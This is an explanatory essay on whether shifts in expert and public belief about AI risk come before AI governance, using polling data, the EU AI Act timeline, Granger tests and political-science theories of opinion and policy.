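# Do Changes in Expert and Public Belief About AI Risk Come Before Changes in AI Governance?

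## What would count as belief changing before policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the laws, executive orders, regulators' rules and company promises that limit how developers build and release AI systems. Governance of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, dates mostly from after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, many voters and officials have also become more worried about AI, about risks ranging from job losses to human extinction. Governments may have responded to this worry, or they may have acted first and led the public to worry. The public and governments may also have both reacted to the technology, or companies and campaign groups may have settled the outcome with little regard to what anyone else believed.

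The events of 2023 show why the order is hard to establish. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in a survey of 31 July to 6 August 2023. On 21 July, ten days before the second survey began, the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that seven AI companies had promised the American government, among other things, to test their systems for dangers before release. The rise in concern and the commitments came within months of each other. Establishing which came first requires defining what counts as concern, whose concern matters, and when a government or company has acted.

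### Belief, statement, salience and preference

A belief is what a person privately thinks about AI risk, such as that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century. A public statement is what the person says publicly about that risk. Salience is how much the issue matters to the person compared with other issues, whichever side they take. A policy preference is what the person wants government to do.

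Belief, public statements, salience and policy preference can each change without the others. A hypothetical researcher, Anna, works at an AI company and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. New experimental results persuade her to raise it to 15%, but she tells nobody because her employer would dislike it. Only her belief has changed. A year later she leaves the company and signs an open letter about the danger. Her public statements have changed, but her estimate is still 15%. At the next election, AI matters more to her vote than taxes do, though she thinks it no more dangerous than before, so the change is in salience. Finally, a colleague convinces her that a licensing scheme she had supported would mainly protect the largest companies from competitors. She drops her support for the scheme but keeps her estimate at 15%, so only her policy preference has changed.

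*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a May 2023 interview that he was leaving Google mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. He may have held his views on AI risk for some time before then, so dating them by the interview risks placing them too late.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and again a year later. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI, yet in 2023 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans supported regulation. If people with similar beliefs can want different policies, a change in belief need not change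 demand for policy.

Salience matters because politicians can safely ignore a concern that doesn't affect how anyone votes. *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, a 2024 study of German attitudes to technologies such as facial recognition, argues that public opinion can exert pressure only where the public sees an issue as relevant. It also notes that AI ethics was not on the agenda of most German citizens.

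Survey questions do not always fit neatly into one of the four categories. Pew's question compares concern with excitement rather than asking how probable a catastrophe is. It also matters what people are worried about. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that in May 2023, 64% of British adults believed robotics and AI would destroy more jobs than they created, while 14% worried about their own current job. They also warn that small differences in terminology can produce very different answers, so an apparent rise between two differently worded polls may not reflect a change in belief.

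### Whose belief, and which decisions

Researchers, the public and policymakers may change their minds at different times, so researchers' beliefs could change before a law and the public's after it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines 74 opinion articles about AI published in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14, and the paper concludes, in findings it calls preliminary, that an academic elite was steering the debate. These articles are public statements that editors chose to print, so they tell us little about what Swedish researchers in general believed or whether any official acted on those beliefs. Sweden's main AI law also comes from the European Union (EU), so the policymakers whose beliefs mattered most were largely outside the country.

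A governance change is a dated decision that binds or commits AI developers, and some kinds take much longer than others. The White House brought together the heads of four AI companies in May 2023 and announced voluntary commitments from seven companies that July. The EU took just over three years to approve its AI law after it was proposed. Two decisions with the same cause may therefore be made years apart.

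The decisions most often at issue are the EU's AI Act, the White House commitments of July 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit that year, and the company commitments and state laws that followed. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The veto should be included too, because anyone who thinks that belief drives policy has to explain the cases where it did not.

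### The date of a policy

A law has several dates, and the choice among them can reverse the apparent order. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the official steps of the AI Act. Suppose that European alarm rose between December 2022 and August 2023, as American concern did. The same law then comes before the alarm or after it, depending on the step:

| Step in the EU AI Act | Date | Apparent order |
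|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the law | 21 April 2021 | Policy first |
| Member governments agree their position | 6 December 2022 | Roughly together |
| Governments and Parliament reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | Belief first |
| Member governments give final approval | 21 May 2024 | Belief first |
| Law enters into force | 1 August 2024 | Belief first |
| Rules for high-risk systems apply, after a delay agreed in 2026 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Belief first, by more than four years |

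The date to compare with changes in belief depends on the claim. If the claim is that public worry put AI on the legislative agenda, the relevant date is when the law was proposed. The EU AI Act was proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the claim is that worry changed what the law requires, a single date for the whole law is too coarse, and we need to know when particular provisions were added.

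The EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, are the ones that matter for frontier models. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the negotiations among member governments, proposed to exclude such systems from the law unless someone used them in combination with a high-risk application (Open Future, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). In December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the governments adopted a position that added provisions on general-purpose AI (European Commission, *Council of EU*). They can hardly have negotiated it in six days, so at least some of the movement on general-purpose AI came before ChatGPT and the public alarm it set off.

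Part of the EU AI Act preceded the alarm about AI, but the later drafting looks more like a reaction to it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023, and describes the European Parliament's text of June 2023 as the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI.

### Common causes, anticipation and leadership

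If belief clearly changed before policy did, it has temporal precedence. A cause has to come before its effect, so this precedence is necessary for belief to have caused the policy change, but it is far from sufficient.

The most obvious difficulty is that a single event may change both belief and policy. The leading candidate is the release of ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the launch as a focusing event, a sudden and visible occurrence that draws attention to a problem. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 widely read English-language news sites, covering six months on either side of the launch. Coverage of AI rose tenfold afterwards, linked AI more closely with danger, and gave more space to experts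 and political leaders. They do not claim to have shown that the release caused these changes, and a before-and-after comparison could not show it. Still, news of the launch plausibly reached voters and ministers through the same headlines.

A common cause can also produce a misleading order. Public opinion can shift within weeks, while a legislature may take years to act. If ChatGPT alarmed the public in early 2023 and separately persuaded officials to begin drafting a law, the alarm would show up in surveys long before the law passed. Belief would appear to lead policy even if the officials had never looked at a poll. Swoboda and colleagues use similar reasoning against a different causal claim, that talk of extinction drew investment into AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT raised investment, which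 then raised concern about where the investment would lead, though they do not test this explanation.

Anticipation can reverse the apparent sequence of events. A government may regulate because it expects voters to become alarmed, and a company may make promises because it expects a law. In the July 2023 fact sheet, the White House announced that it was developing an executive order, which President Biden issued in October. A company that tightened its safety practices in August because it expected the order would seem to have acted before the policy it was responding to.

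Leaders may also shape opinion before they act on it. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Sören Holmberg's work on computers and robotics in Sweden in the 1980s and 1990s, where voters followed the opinions of party representatives rather than the reverse. In the United States, the president and vice president met AI executives in May 2023, and the president met AI experts in June, before the July announcement. If such meetings and speeches raised public concern, a survey would show concern rising before the decision even though the government had caused the rise. It is unknown how much of the 14-point rise in Pew's figures, if any, happened this way.

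### The Granger test

Economists met the same problem with series such as money and prices, and the tool they use most is the Granger test. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed that one series causes another, in a limited sense, if its past values improve the prediction of the other beyond what all other available information, including that series' own past, can do. In practice researchers use only the few series they have. Write *P* for a measure of policy in each period *t*, such as the number of AI rules adopted, and *B* for a measure of belief:

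Pₜ = Σ aⱼPₜ₋ⱼ + Σ bⱼBₜ₋ⱼ + eₜ

Bₜ = Σ cⱼPₜ₋ⱼ + Σ dⱼBₜ₋ⱼ + uₜ

Each sum runs over past periods (*j* = 1, 2 and so on), and *e* and *u* are random errors. If any of the *b* coefficients differs from zero, past belief helps predict policy, so belief "Granger-causes" policy. If any *c* differs from zero, policy Granger-causes belief. Both can hold at once, which Granger called feedback.

The test measures whether past belief helps predict policy, so a common cause can produce a misleading positive result. In one of Granger's own examples, which fits the AI case closely, a hidden series drives two others. Here the hidden series might be the power of the AI systems that people can see and use. Belief follows it in the same period and policy follows it one period later, each with some random error. Past belief then helps predict present policy, and the test comes out positive, although changing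 people's beliefs would do nothing to policy. The false result disappears once the hidden series is included in the equations. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, draw the general lesson that adding variables can reverse a conclusion about which series Granger-causes which.

The statistician Udny Yule showed in 1926 that when two unrelated series both wander without returning to a fixed level, a standard significance test finds a connection more than 70% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. AI concern and AI legislation have both risen since 2022, so a correlation between their levels is weak evidence that the two are connected.

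There is also very little data. A yearly survey begun in 2022 has at most five readings by the end of 2026. If the equations include values from the previous two years, the first two readings serve only as past values. That leaves three observations, which are too few to estimate four coefficients.

### A worked example

Pew measured concern about AI at 38% one winter and 52% at the start of the following August. The White House commitments came between the two surveys, in July. The 14-point rise is far too large to be sampling error in a survey of 11,201 people, but at least three different sequences of events could have produced these figures.

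In one scenario, concern climbs to 52% by the end of March and stays there, and the companies make their commitments almost four months later, so belief moves first. In another, policy moves first because concern remains at 38% until 21 July, when people hear about the commitments and conclude that AI must be dangerous if the president is securing them. All of the rise then comes in the ten days before the second survey. In a third, concern rises in a straight line from mid-December. It is about 51% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that belief moved first, but only about 47% in mid-May, the month in which the White House called in the chief executives, and the officials involved may have made up their minds earlier still.

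A jump of 14 points in ten days would be remarkably fast, which is a reason to doubt the second history. But that doubt rests on general knowledge of how opinion behaves, because two readings on either side of the event can't show when opinion moved between them. Granger explained that when observations are too far apart, a change in one series appears simultaneous with a later change in another. Pew's December survey also took place after ChatGPT's release, so the 38% already includes any alarm that the release caused in its first days.

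Researchers could tell the three histories apart if they had monthly answers to one unchanged question, starting well before November 2022, and a record of when officials and companies settled on the commitments. In 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States. Even with monthly data, ChatGPT could have caused both the concern and the commitments. To address this, researchers would have to compare people or governments that experienced the same events but changed their beliefs by different amounts, or change some people's beliefs in an experiment and see whether their decisions changed as a result.

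## Theories of which moves first

Political scientists have spent decades studying whether governments follow public opinion, mostly on issues such as defence spending, trade and pollution. They disagree about whether opinion or policy changes first because they disagree about what causes governments to act. Each theory implies an order of events that researchers could look for in the record on AI.

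### Elections

The most familiar theory is electoral responsiveness, in which policy follows what voters want because politicians want to win elections. Its best-known version is the median voter theorem, which holds that two parties competing for votes will both adopt the position of the voter in the middle. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) credits Harold Hotelling with stating the idea and Duncan Black with proving it.

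Suppose five voters rate how strict AI rules should be from 0 to 10, and answer 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9. A party that proposes 4 beats one that proposes 6, because three of the five voters are closer to 4. Then a frightening incident shifts the answers to 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The middle voter now wants 7, and a party that stays at 4 loses to one that moves to 7.

In this theory, belief changes first, then policy preferences, then policy. The delay may be short, since politicians can respond to polls without first losing an election. It would count against the theory if governments regularly tightened AI rules before voters wanted them to, or if they did not respond to a large, lasting shift in opinion on an issue voters cared about.

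The median voter theorem assumes that preferences lie along a single line from lax to strict. But a voter may want strict rules on automated hiring and lax ones on research. Kenneth Arrow and later theorists showed that when preferences vary in several ways at once, majority rule may produce no stable winner, which leaves parties with no middle position to follow. Gilens and Page reply that this instability may never occur in practice, because outcomes depend on how institutions work and what voters actually prefer.

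The theory that public opinion drives policy is harder to test because it can also fit a government that regulates in anticipation of public alarm. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinion" for the judgement that politicians expect voters to make later. Gilens and Page think that latent and expressed preferences seldom differ much, because collective preferences are usually stable. Their argument is weaker for AI, since concern rose quickly after ChatGPT's release.

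### The public as a thermostat

Opinion may also react to policy. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. Write *P\** for the level of policy that the public would ideally like and *P* for the actual level. The public's relative preference *R*, or how much more policy it wants, is the difference:

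R = P\* − P

A poll that asks whether government should regulate AI more is measuring *R*. The answers depend partly on how much regulation people think they already have. Using Δ for the change since the previous period, the feedback equation is:

ΔRₜ = β₁ΔP\*ₜ + β₂ΔPₜ + eₜ, with β₁ > 0 and β₂ < 0

Demand for more policy rises when the public's ideal rises, and falls when government supplies more. If all three quantities shared one scale, β₁ would be 1 and β₂ would be −1. Surveys and budgets use different units, so Wlezien predicted only the signs. A second equation describes representation, the government's response to unmet demand:

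ΔPₜ = γRₜ₋₁ + vₜ, with γ > 0

In this invented example, *P* is the strictness of AI rules on a scale from 0 to 100. The government legislates in large packages and tends to overshoot, so γ is 1.5. There are no random errors.

| Period | Ideal, P\* | Policy, P | Demand for more, R | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | The public is content |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 | A striking AI release alarms people |
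| 3 | 60 | 80 | −20 | Government adds 1.5 × 40 = 60, and people now want less |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 10 | Government removes 1.5 × 20 = 30, and people want a little more |

Opinion changes policy in period 3, and the new policy immediately changes opinion, which changes policy again in period 4. A researcher with data only from periods 2 and 3 would see demand for regulation fall sharply as regulation grew, and might conclude that the government was defying the public. Yet the public's ideal level of regulation stays at 60 from period 2 onwards. People may think AI is just as dangerous in period 4 as in period 2 but give pollsters very different answers about regulation.

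Wlezien tested the feedback equation on American federal spending from 1977 to 1991. Surveys asked whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount, and net support was the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". Nobody had measured the public's ideal level of defence spending, so Wlezien used dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. With that held constant, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 percentage points for each 1% increase in real defence appropriations. For five social programmes taken together, the fall was only 0.18 points.

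Most of the public's reaction to a defence budget already appeared in December polls, just after Congress had decided on the funding. As Wlezien warned, averaging a year's polls hides this reaction and exaggerates how far policy follows opinion. Yearly averages of AI polls would have the same flaw.

Many political scientists doubt that the public knows enough to behave like this. Stuart Soroka, who developed the model further with Wlezien, grants in the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left* that research on public ignorance is partly right. But he says the public's average preferences often respond sensibly to policy, which is possible because individual mistakes can cancel out. The model did less well on crime, foreign aid and space exploration, where Wlezien thought people took in little information about government decisions. People probably follow most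 AI rules more as they follow space budgets than defence budgets, so thermostatic feedback is most likely after decisions that get heavy news coverage. It would count against the model if demand for stricter rules kept climbing after a heavily covered decision to tighten them, with no new alarm to explain it.

### Cues from leaders

Voters may also take their views from the people who govern them. The political scientist John Zaller described this top-down process in his 1992 receive-accept-sample model. People receive messages from politicians, experts and journalists, and those who follow politics closely receive more of them. They reject some messages, mainly those they can tell conflict with their values, and accept the rest. When a pollster asks them a question, they average whichever accepted messages come to mind.

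Suppose a voter has absorbed two arguments for regulating AI and two against, so her answer to a poll could go either way. Then a president and several famous scientists spend a month warning about AI on the news, and she absorbs three more arguments for regulation. She now tells the pollster that she supports regulation, though she has hardly thought about the subject.

On this account, leaders' statements come first and public opinion follows. Policy may change before or after opinion does, because leaders may be building support for a decision they have already made. If the theory is right, people who follow politics closely should change their views early, and if party leaders disagree, their supporters should split along the same lines. If the public became alarmed while leaders were silent or reassuring, that would be evidence against the theory.

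*Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion* (2012) reports that opinion in the months before the Iraq war did not follow the pattern Zaller's model predicts, which suggests that people can sometimes judge information for themselves. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller conceded that his 1992 book had overstated the importance of opinions that elites induce and understated the importance of those they cannot easily shape, but he maintained that the core of the model was sound. The concession probably matters more for risks to jobs than for extinction, because workers can see for themselves whether a chatbot does part of their job, while nobody has experienced human extinction. Views about extinction should therefore depend more on what prominent people say.

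### Experts who advise governments

Experts can also influence policy without persuading the public. *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) describes how they do this through epistemic communities, which are groups of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim.

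The process starts when officials, often after a crisis, face a technical problem they do not understand and ask specialists what is causing it and what would help. The specialists define the problem and rule out some options as unworkable. Some of them take posts in regulatory agencies or international bodies, and their ideas spread from one government to another. The protection of the ozone layer is the standard example.

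In Haas's theory, expert agreement comes first, then officials' beliefs, then policy, and the public may play no part. Haas also allows that the experts' findings may reach the news and alarm voters and officials at the same time. Public concern would then come before the policy without being needed for it.

AI researchers as a whole would not qualify as an epistemic community. Haas similarly distinguished economists, who form a profession, from a school such as the Keynesians, who might form an epistemic community. The most likely candidate in AI is a smaller group whose members agree on how advanced systems could cause a catastrophe and on what governments should do about it. If the theory is right, governments that this group advises should act earlier than similar governments that it does not advise. If advised and unadvised governments adopted similar policies at similar times, that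 would suggest the advice made little difference.

Haas accepted that some politicians choose experts who will endorse what they already want to do, and that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve, but argued that experts chosen this way sometimes steer policy towards goals the politicians never had in mind. Haas also argued that such experts can be told apart from lobbyists because, unlike interest groups, they would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs. The evidence that experts generally lead is fairly narrow, though. Cross (2013) observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of the research has focused on groups of scientists.

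### Waiting proposals and sudden attention

In some theories, no single group always moves first. John Kingdon's 1984 multiple streams framework, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain it, divides policymaking into three streams: problems, policy proposals and politics. Specialists develop proposals while few people in power are interested. An event then draws attention to a problem. If politicians also have the motive and opportunity to act, a policy window opens, and advocates can present an existing proposal as the solution.

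Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that proposals may have to exist beforehand because attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch. They add that most policy windows close before anyone uses them. On this account, specialists' beliefs come long before a law and public alarm comes shortly before it, but the law's contents are older than the alarm. The EU's work on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT partly fits this pattern. California's vetoed bill looks like a case in which a problem and a proposal came together but political conditions were unfavorable.

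Critics can fairly complain that anyone looking back at a law will find a problem, a proposal and some politics. The framework is easier to test when researchers use dated drafts and include proposals that failed. A law whose main provisions nobody had suggested before the triggering event would count against it. Researchers also need to separate attention from adoption. DeLeo and colleagues describe an open window as leading to agenda-setting, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats formal adoption as a further stage, in which one idea has to be chosen over competing ones.

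Punctuated equilibrium theory explains why policy can stay the same for years and then change abruptly. In Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, stability comes from negative feedback. A small circle of specialists and officials handles an issue, and pressure from one side provokes pressure from the other. Positive feedback takes over when the issue spreads beyond that circle. Leaders respond to public worry by talking about the issue more, which worries the public further. Other institutions join in and copy one another. For example, action against the American tobacco industry grew largely out of legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others then adopted.

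During a burst, belief and policy reinforce each other, so the question of which came first may have no useful answer. In the thermostat model, by contrast, more policy reduces demand for more policy. Baumgartner and Jones hold that politics contains both kinds of feedback, though not for the same issue at the same time. A finding from the burst of 2023 may therefore not apply to calmer years.

The theory does not predict when a burst will begin, and almost any history contains some quiet periods and some busy ones, so finding that pattern is weak evidence for it. Its defenders can reply that it does predict what happens during a burst, which is that attention spreads to new institutions and each change makes the next more likely. Major AI laws would count against the theory if they came from the usual committees with little public attention and nobody elsewhere copied them.

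In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described a related pattern called the issue-attention cycle. At first, only some experts or interest groups are alarmed by a problem. A dramatic event then brings public alarm and enthusiasm for a solution. Once people realise what the solution would cost, interest declines and the issue gets little attention for a long time.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, objected that Downs had not made clear whether government acts before or after people realise the costs. The order matters because a government that acts early creates agencies that outlast public interest. They examined 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982 and found that activity in a policy area peaked in the same period as public concern or in the next one. In areas with enough data on either side of the peak, activity was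 on average 66% higher afterwards than before. This supports a version of the cycle in which interest fades but government does not return to its earlier level of activity. However, they grouped the changes by decade, which is too coarse to settle the order of events in a single year such as 2023. A surge of new AI agencies long after public concern had faded would not fit the pattern.

### Organised interests

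The theories above all give somebody's beliefs a causal role. According to interest-based theories, money and organisation decide policy, and the beliefs people cite mostly justify what they already wanted. Mancur Olson's free-rider problem explains how a few companies could defeat a large majority. An AI safety rule might cost five companies $100 million each and benefit 300 million people by $10 each. The total benefit would be $3 billion, six times the cost, but each company would still have good reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone would campaign for $10.

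The companies then supply officials with information, draft legislation and fund election campaigns. George Stigler argued that industries can capture their regulators, and a large AI company might welcome regulation such as a licensing scheme that its smaller rivals could not afford. In this theory, commercial interests come before policy and shape it, and companies make public arguments about risk when doing so is useful to them. A company's warnings should therefore change when its commercial position changes, even if the evidence about danger does not.

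This account also offers another explanation for why electoral responsiveness seems to fit the evidence. American federal policy agrees with majority opinion about two-thirds of the time, but ordinary citizens often want the same things as the rich or organised groups, so public opinion could appear to lead policy without influencing it. Gilens and Page compared these groups' preferences across 1,779 policy issues and found that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none.

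In older studies, by contrast, Raymond Bauer, Ithiel Pool and Lewis Dexter found that business had little or no effect on the renewal of American trade legislation, and Lester Milbrath rated lobbyists' influence as very low after interviewing lobbyists and members of Congress. Gilens and Page reply that many case studies, including E. E. Schattschneider's account of the Smoot-Hawley tariff, show interest groups getting what they want. Schattschneider also suggested that business tends to win when a conflict is narrow and few people are paying attention. If so, public belief could matter more for a prominent AI bill than for a technical standard. If costly rules passed despite united opposition from AI companies, that would be strong evidence against the claim that organised money always determines policy.

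### The predictions compared

| Theory | Predicted order | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral responsiveness | Public preferences, then policy | Politicians change position after voters do, or lose to rivals who have |
| Thermostat | Public preferences, then policy, then a reversal in demand | Demand for more regulation falls after a well-publicised law, while belief in the danger holds steady |
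| Elite cues | Leaders' statements, then public opinion, with policy before or after | Attentive voters move early, towards the leaders they trust |
| Epistemic communities | Expert agreement, then officials' beliefs, then policy | Governments that consult the experts act earlier, even where the public is indifferent |
| Multiple streams | Specialists' proposals, then an event and public attention, then policy | The law closely resembles drafts older than the event |
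| Punctuated equilibrium | Long calm, then attention and policy rising together | New institutions take up the issue and copy one another |
| Issue-attention cycle | Expert alarm, then an event and public alarm, with policy near the peak | Interest fades as costs become clear, but the new agencies remain |
| Organised interests | Commercial interests, then policy, with arguments about risk to suit | Policy follows lobbying even when public opinion points the other way |

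## Studies of public opinion and policy on other issues

Political scientists have tested parts of these theories using decades of American polls and policy decisions. Their conclusions range from a nearly perfect translation of public opinion into policy to almost no influence for the average citizen. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define a match between opinion and policy differently.

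### Changes in opinion and changes in policy

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. They used poll questions that the same organisation had asked more than once in identical words, so that a change in wording could not be mistaken for a change in opinion. When opinion changed by more than sampling error could easily explain, usually about 6 percentage points, they checked whether policy had moved in the same direction, and called the two changes congruent if it had.

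Congruence concerns only the direction of change. Suppose support for licensing AI developers rises from 30% to 42% and the government then introduces licensing. The changes are congruent even though 58% of people still don't support the policy.

Page and Shapiro found that public opinion and policy often changed in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They concluded that opinion was often a proximate cause of policy, and that it affected policy more than policy affected opinion. But they warned against inferring that American government is responsive in general.

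A large, lasting change in public opinion is unlikely to be polling noise, and politicians can expect it to matter at the next election. Ignoring it is also riskier when the issue is salient. However, large changes on salient issues often follow wars, recessions or scandals, which officials notice too. The cases in which policy follows opinion most reliably are therefore probably also those in which the same event is most likely to have caused both changes.

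Large changes are also uncommon. Page and Shapiro later expanded their collection to 1,128 repeated questions and found no detectable change in opinion on 58% of them. Of the 556 detectable changes, 44% were smaller than 10 points. The 14-point rise in Pew's measure of concern about AI looks large by comparison, though Pew asked about a feeling rather than a policy.

### Leaders and experts who move opinion first

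Leaders may have caused some of the changes in opinion that came before these policies. Wikisum's *Page and Shapiro*, a set of anonymous graduate-student notes, raises this objection to the 1983 article. According to the notes, Page and Shapiro considered whether policies change opinion after they are adopted, but did not deal adequately with how politicians influence opinion beforehand.

Later work by the same researchers makes the objection more serious. In *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987), Page, Shapiro and Dempsey compared answers to 80 pairs of identical policy questions, asked about three months apart on average. They and their assistants read summaries of the television news from two months before the first poll until the second, and scored each relevant statement or action from −2 (clearly against the policy) to +2 (clearly for it). They did this without knowing how opinion had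 changed.

The researchers then predicted support in the second poll from support in the first and from the news about ten types of source. The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in support for one extra story that leaned towards the policy and appeared between the polls.

| Source of the statement or action | Change in support | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Television commentators and reporters | +4.3 | Yes |
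| Experts and research studies | +3.4 | Yes |
| Events with no identifiable human actor | +0.5 | No |
| Opposition party | +0.4 | Borderline |
| President | +0.3 | No |
| Interest groups | −0.4 | Borderline |
| Courts | −2.0 | Yes, but unstable across sets of cases |

Page and colleagues doubted that a few commentators could have so much influence alone. They thought the commentary might reflect a consensus among elites, or a slant in the rest of the coverage. The finding on experts is easier to believe. In 1979 many retired generals and arms specialists spoke against the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and public support for it fell by 19 points between June and November. Public opinion could also have influenced which experts appeared on television. But experts don't face elections, so they have less reason than politicians to change their position when the public does.

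The size of the expert effect is very uncertain. With 21 predictors and only 80 cases, the margin of error runs from about half a point to about six points per story. The data also come from a period when three networks supplied most television news, and a single expert today probably reaches a smaller share of the public.

The 1981 sale of AWACS surveillance aircraft to Saudi Arabia shows how the order of events can mislead when leaders shape opinion. President Reagan argued for the sale, experts appear to have helped build support for it, and opinion moved in its favour. Comparing the polls only with the date of approval would show opinion moving first, though Reagan had wanted the sale all along. But presidents with approval ratings below 50% had no detectable effect on opinion, while popular ones seemed to gain about half a point of support per news story, an estimate that fell just short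 of statistical significance.

The weak result for events is relevant to ChatGPT's role as a common cause. Page and colleagues inferred that events change opinion mainly through what other people say about them. If so, ChatGPT's release may have worried the public partly because experts and journalists described it as worrying. But people could try ChatGPT for themselves, unlike an arms treaty, so its direct effect on opinion may have been larger.

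Pollsters often first ask about a proposal while it is prominent in the news, when support is unusually high. In the 80 cases, support fell by an average of 2.7 points between the first and second polls. A first poll on an AI bill may therefore measure support near its peak, and a later fall would not necessarily mean that the public has turned against regulation.

### Small yearly effects that add up

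A study that looks for a policy response within a few months can miss a slow one. In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, Caughey and Warshaw (2018) measured how liberal each American state's public and policies were on economic and social issues from 1936 to 2014, and tested whether the public's liberalism predicted later policy changes.

Their method is a dynamic regression, which takes account of policy's own past. In a simplified form, with *P* for policy and *O* for opinion in year *t*, it is:

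Pₜ = ρPₜ₋₁ + βOₜ₋₁ + eₜ

This is the policy equation of the Granger test with a single past year. ρ is the proportion of last year's policy that carries over, and β is the effect of last year's opinion. If opinion shifts permanently by one unit, policy will have moved by β(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ) after *n* years, which approaches β/(1 − ρ) as *n* grows.

As a made-up example, suppose that ρ is 0.95, β is 0.05, and a state's public becomes 10 points more liberal and stays there. Policy would have moved 0.5 points after one year, 1.9 after four, 4.0 after ten and 6.4 after twenty, and it would eventually move the full 10. A researcher who looked only at the first year would conclude that opinion had little effect on policy.

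Caughey and Warshaw found that policy responded gradually to public opinion on economic issues, and more strongly on social issues. Small adjustments added up to large policy shifts over many years. Changes in which party held power explained only a fraction of the response, so much of it seems to have come from sitting politicians changing their positions. This supports the idea that politicians adapt to public opinion before voters remove them.

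Responsiveness also increased over the period, but it did not seem to depend on a state's campaign finance rules. If donations were the main way business overrode the public, states that restricted them should have responded more. The result is only modest evidence against the interest-based theories, though, because companies that face limits on donations can still lobby and supply officials with information.

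Comparing states protects better against common causes than following a single country, because a national event affects every state at once. But the comparison can't rule out local causes, such as a factory closure that changes both what a state's voters want and what its officials do.

Studies that use broad measures of opinion and policy tend to find the closest connection between them. Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson compared the national "public mood" for more or less government with overall government activity and reported "nearly a one-to-one translation of preferences into policy", according to Gilens in *Public Opinion and Democratic Responsiveness*. But knowing that the public has become more liberal, or wants more government, tells us little about whether it wants outside testing of AI models. Public opinion could drive the general direction of policy without affecting a particular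 AI law.

### Majorities that do not get their way

The connection looks much weaker when researchers examine specific proposals. The political scientist Alan Monroe compared what the majority in a poll wanted with what the government did afterwards. He counted an outcome as consistent if the majority favoured a change that then happened, or opposed one that did not. Gilens made the same comparison for a later period, allowing four years for a change to happen. If the poll mentioned a specific amount, the change had to reach at least 80% of it to count.

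| Period | Researcher | Poll questions | Questions per year | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1979 | Monroe | 327 | 16 | 63% |
| 1981–1993 | Monroe | 566 | 44 | 55% |
| 1992–1998 | Gilens | 754 | 108 | 49% |

This apparent steady decline in democracy remained when Gilens adjusted for the changing mix of policy areas, but he suspected that it came from a change in the questions pollsters asked. By the 1990s they were asking far more questions each year, and many of the additional ones probably concerned obscure issues. Monroe had found that consistency was substantially higher on issues the public considered important, so adding obscure issues would lower average consistency even if politicians behaved as before.

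Even if the public influences policy, outcomes can match the majority's wishes only 49% of the time, about as often as if the government tossed a coin, because most proposals fail whether or not people like them. For example, if 70 of 100 proposals have majority support, the government might adopt 21 of those 70 and 3 of the 30 unpopular ones. The outcome would match the majority's wishes in only 48 cases, the 21 popular proposals that passed and the 27 unpopular ones that failed, but a popular proposal would be three times as likely to pass as an unpopular one. Gilens found that proposals with more support were more likely to become policy.

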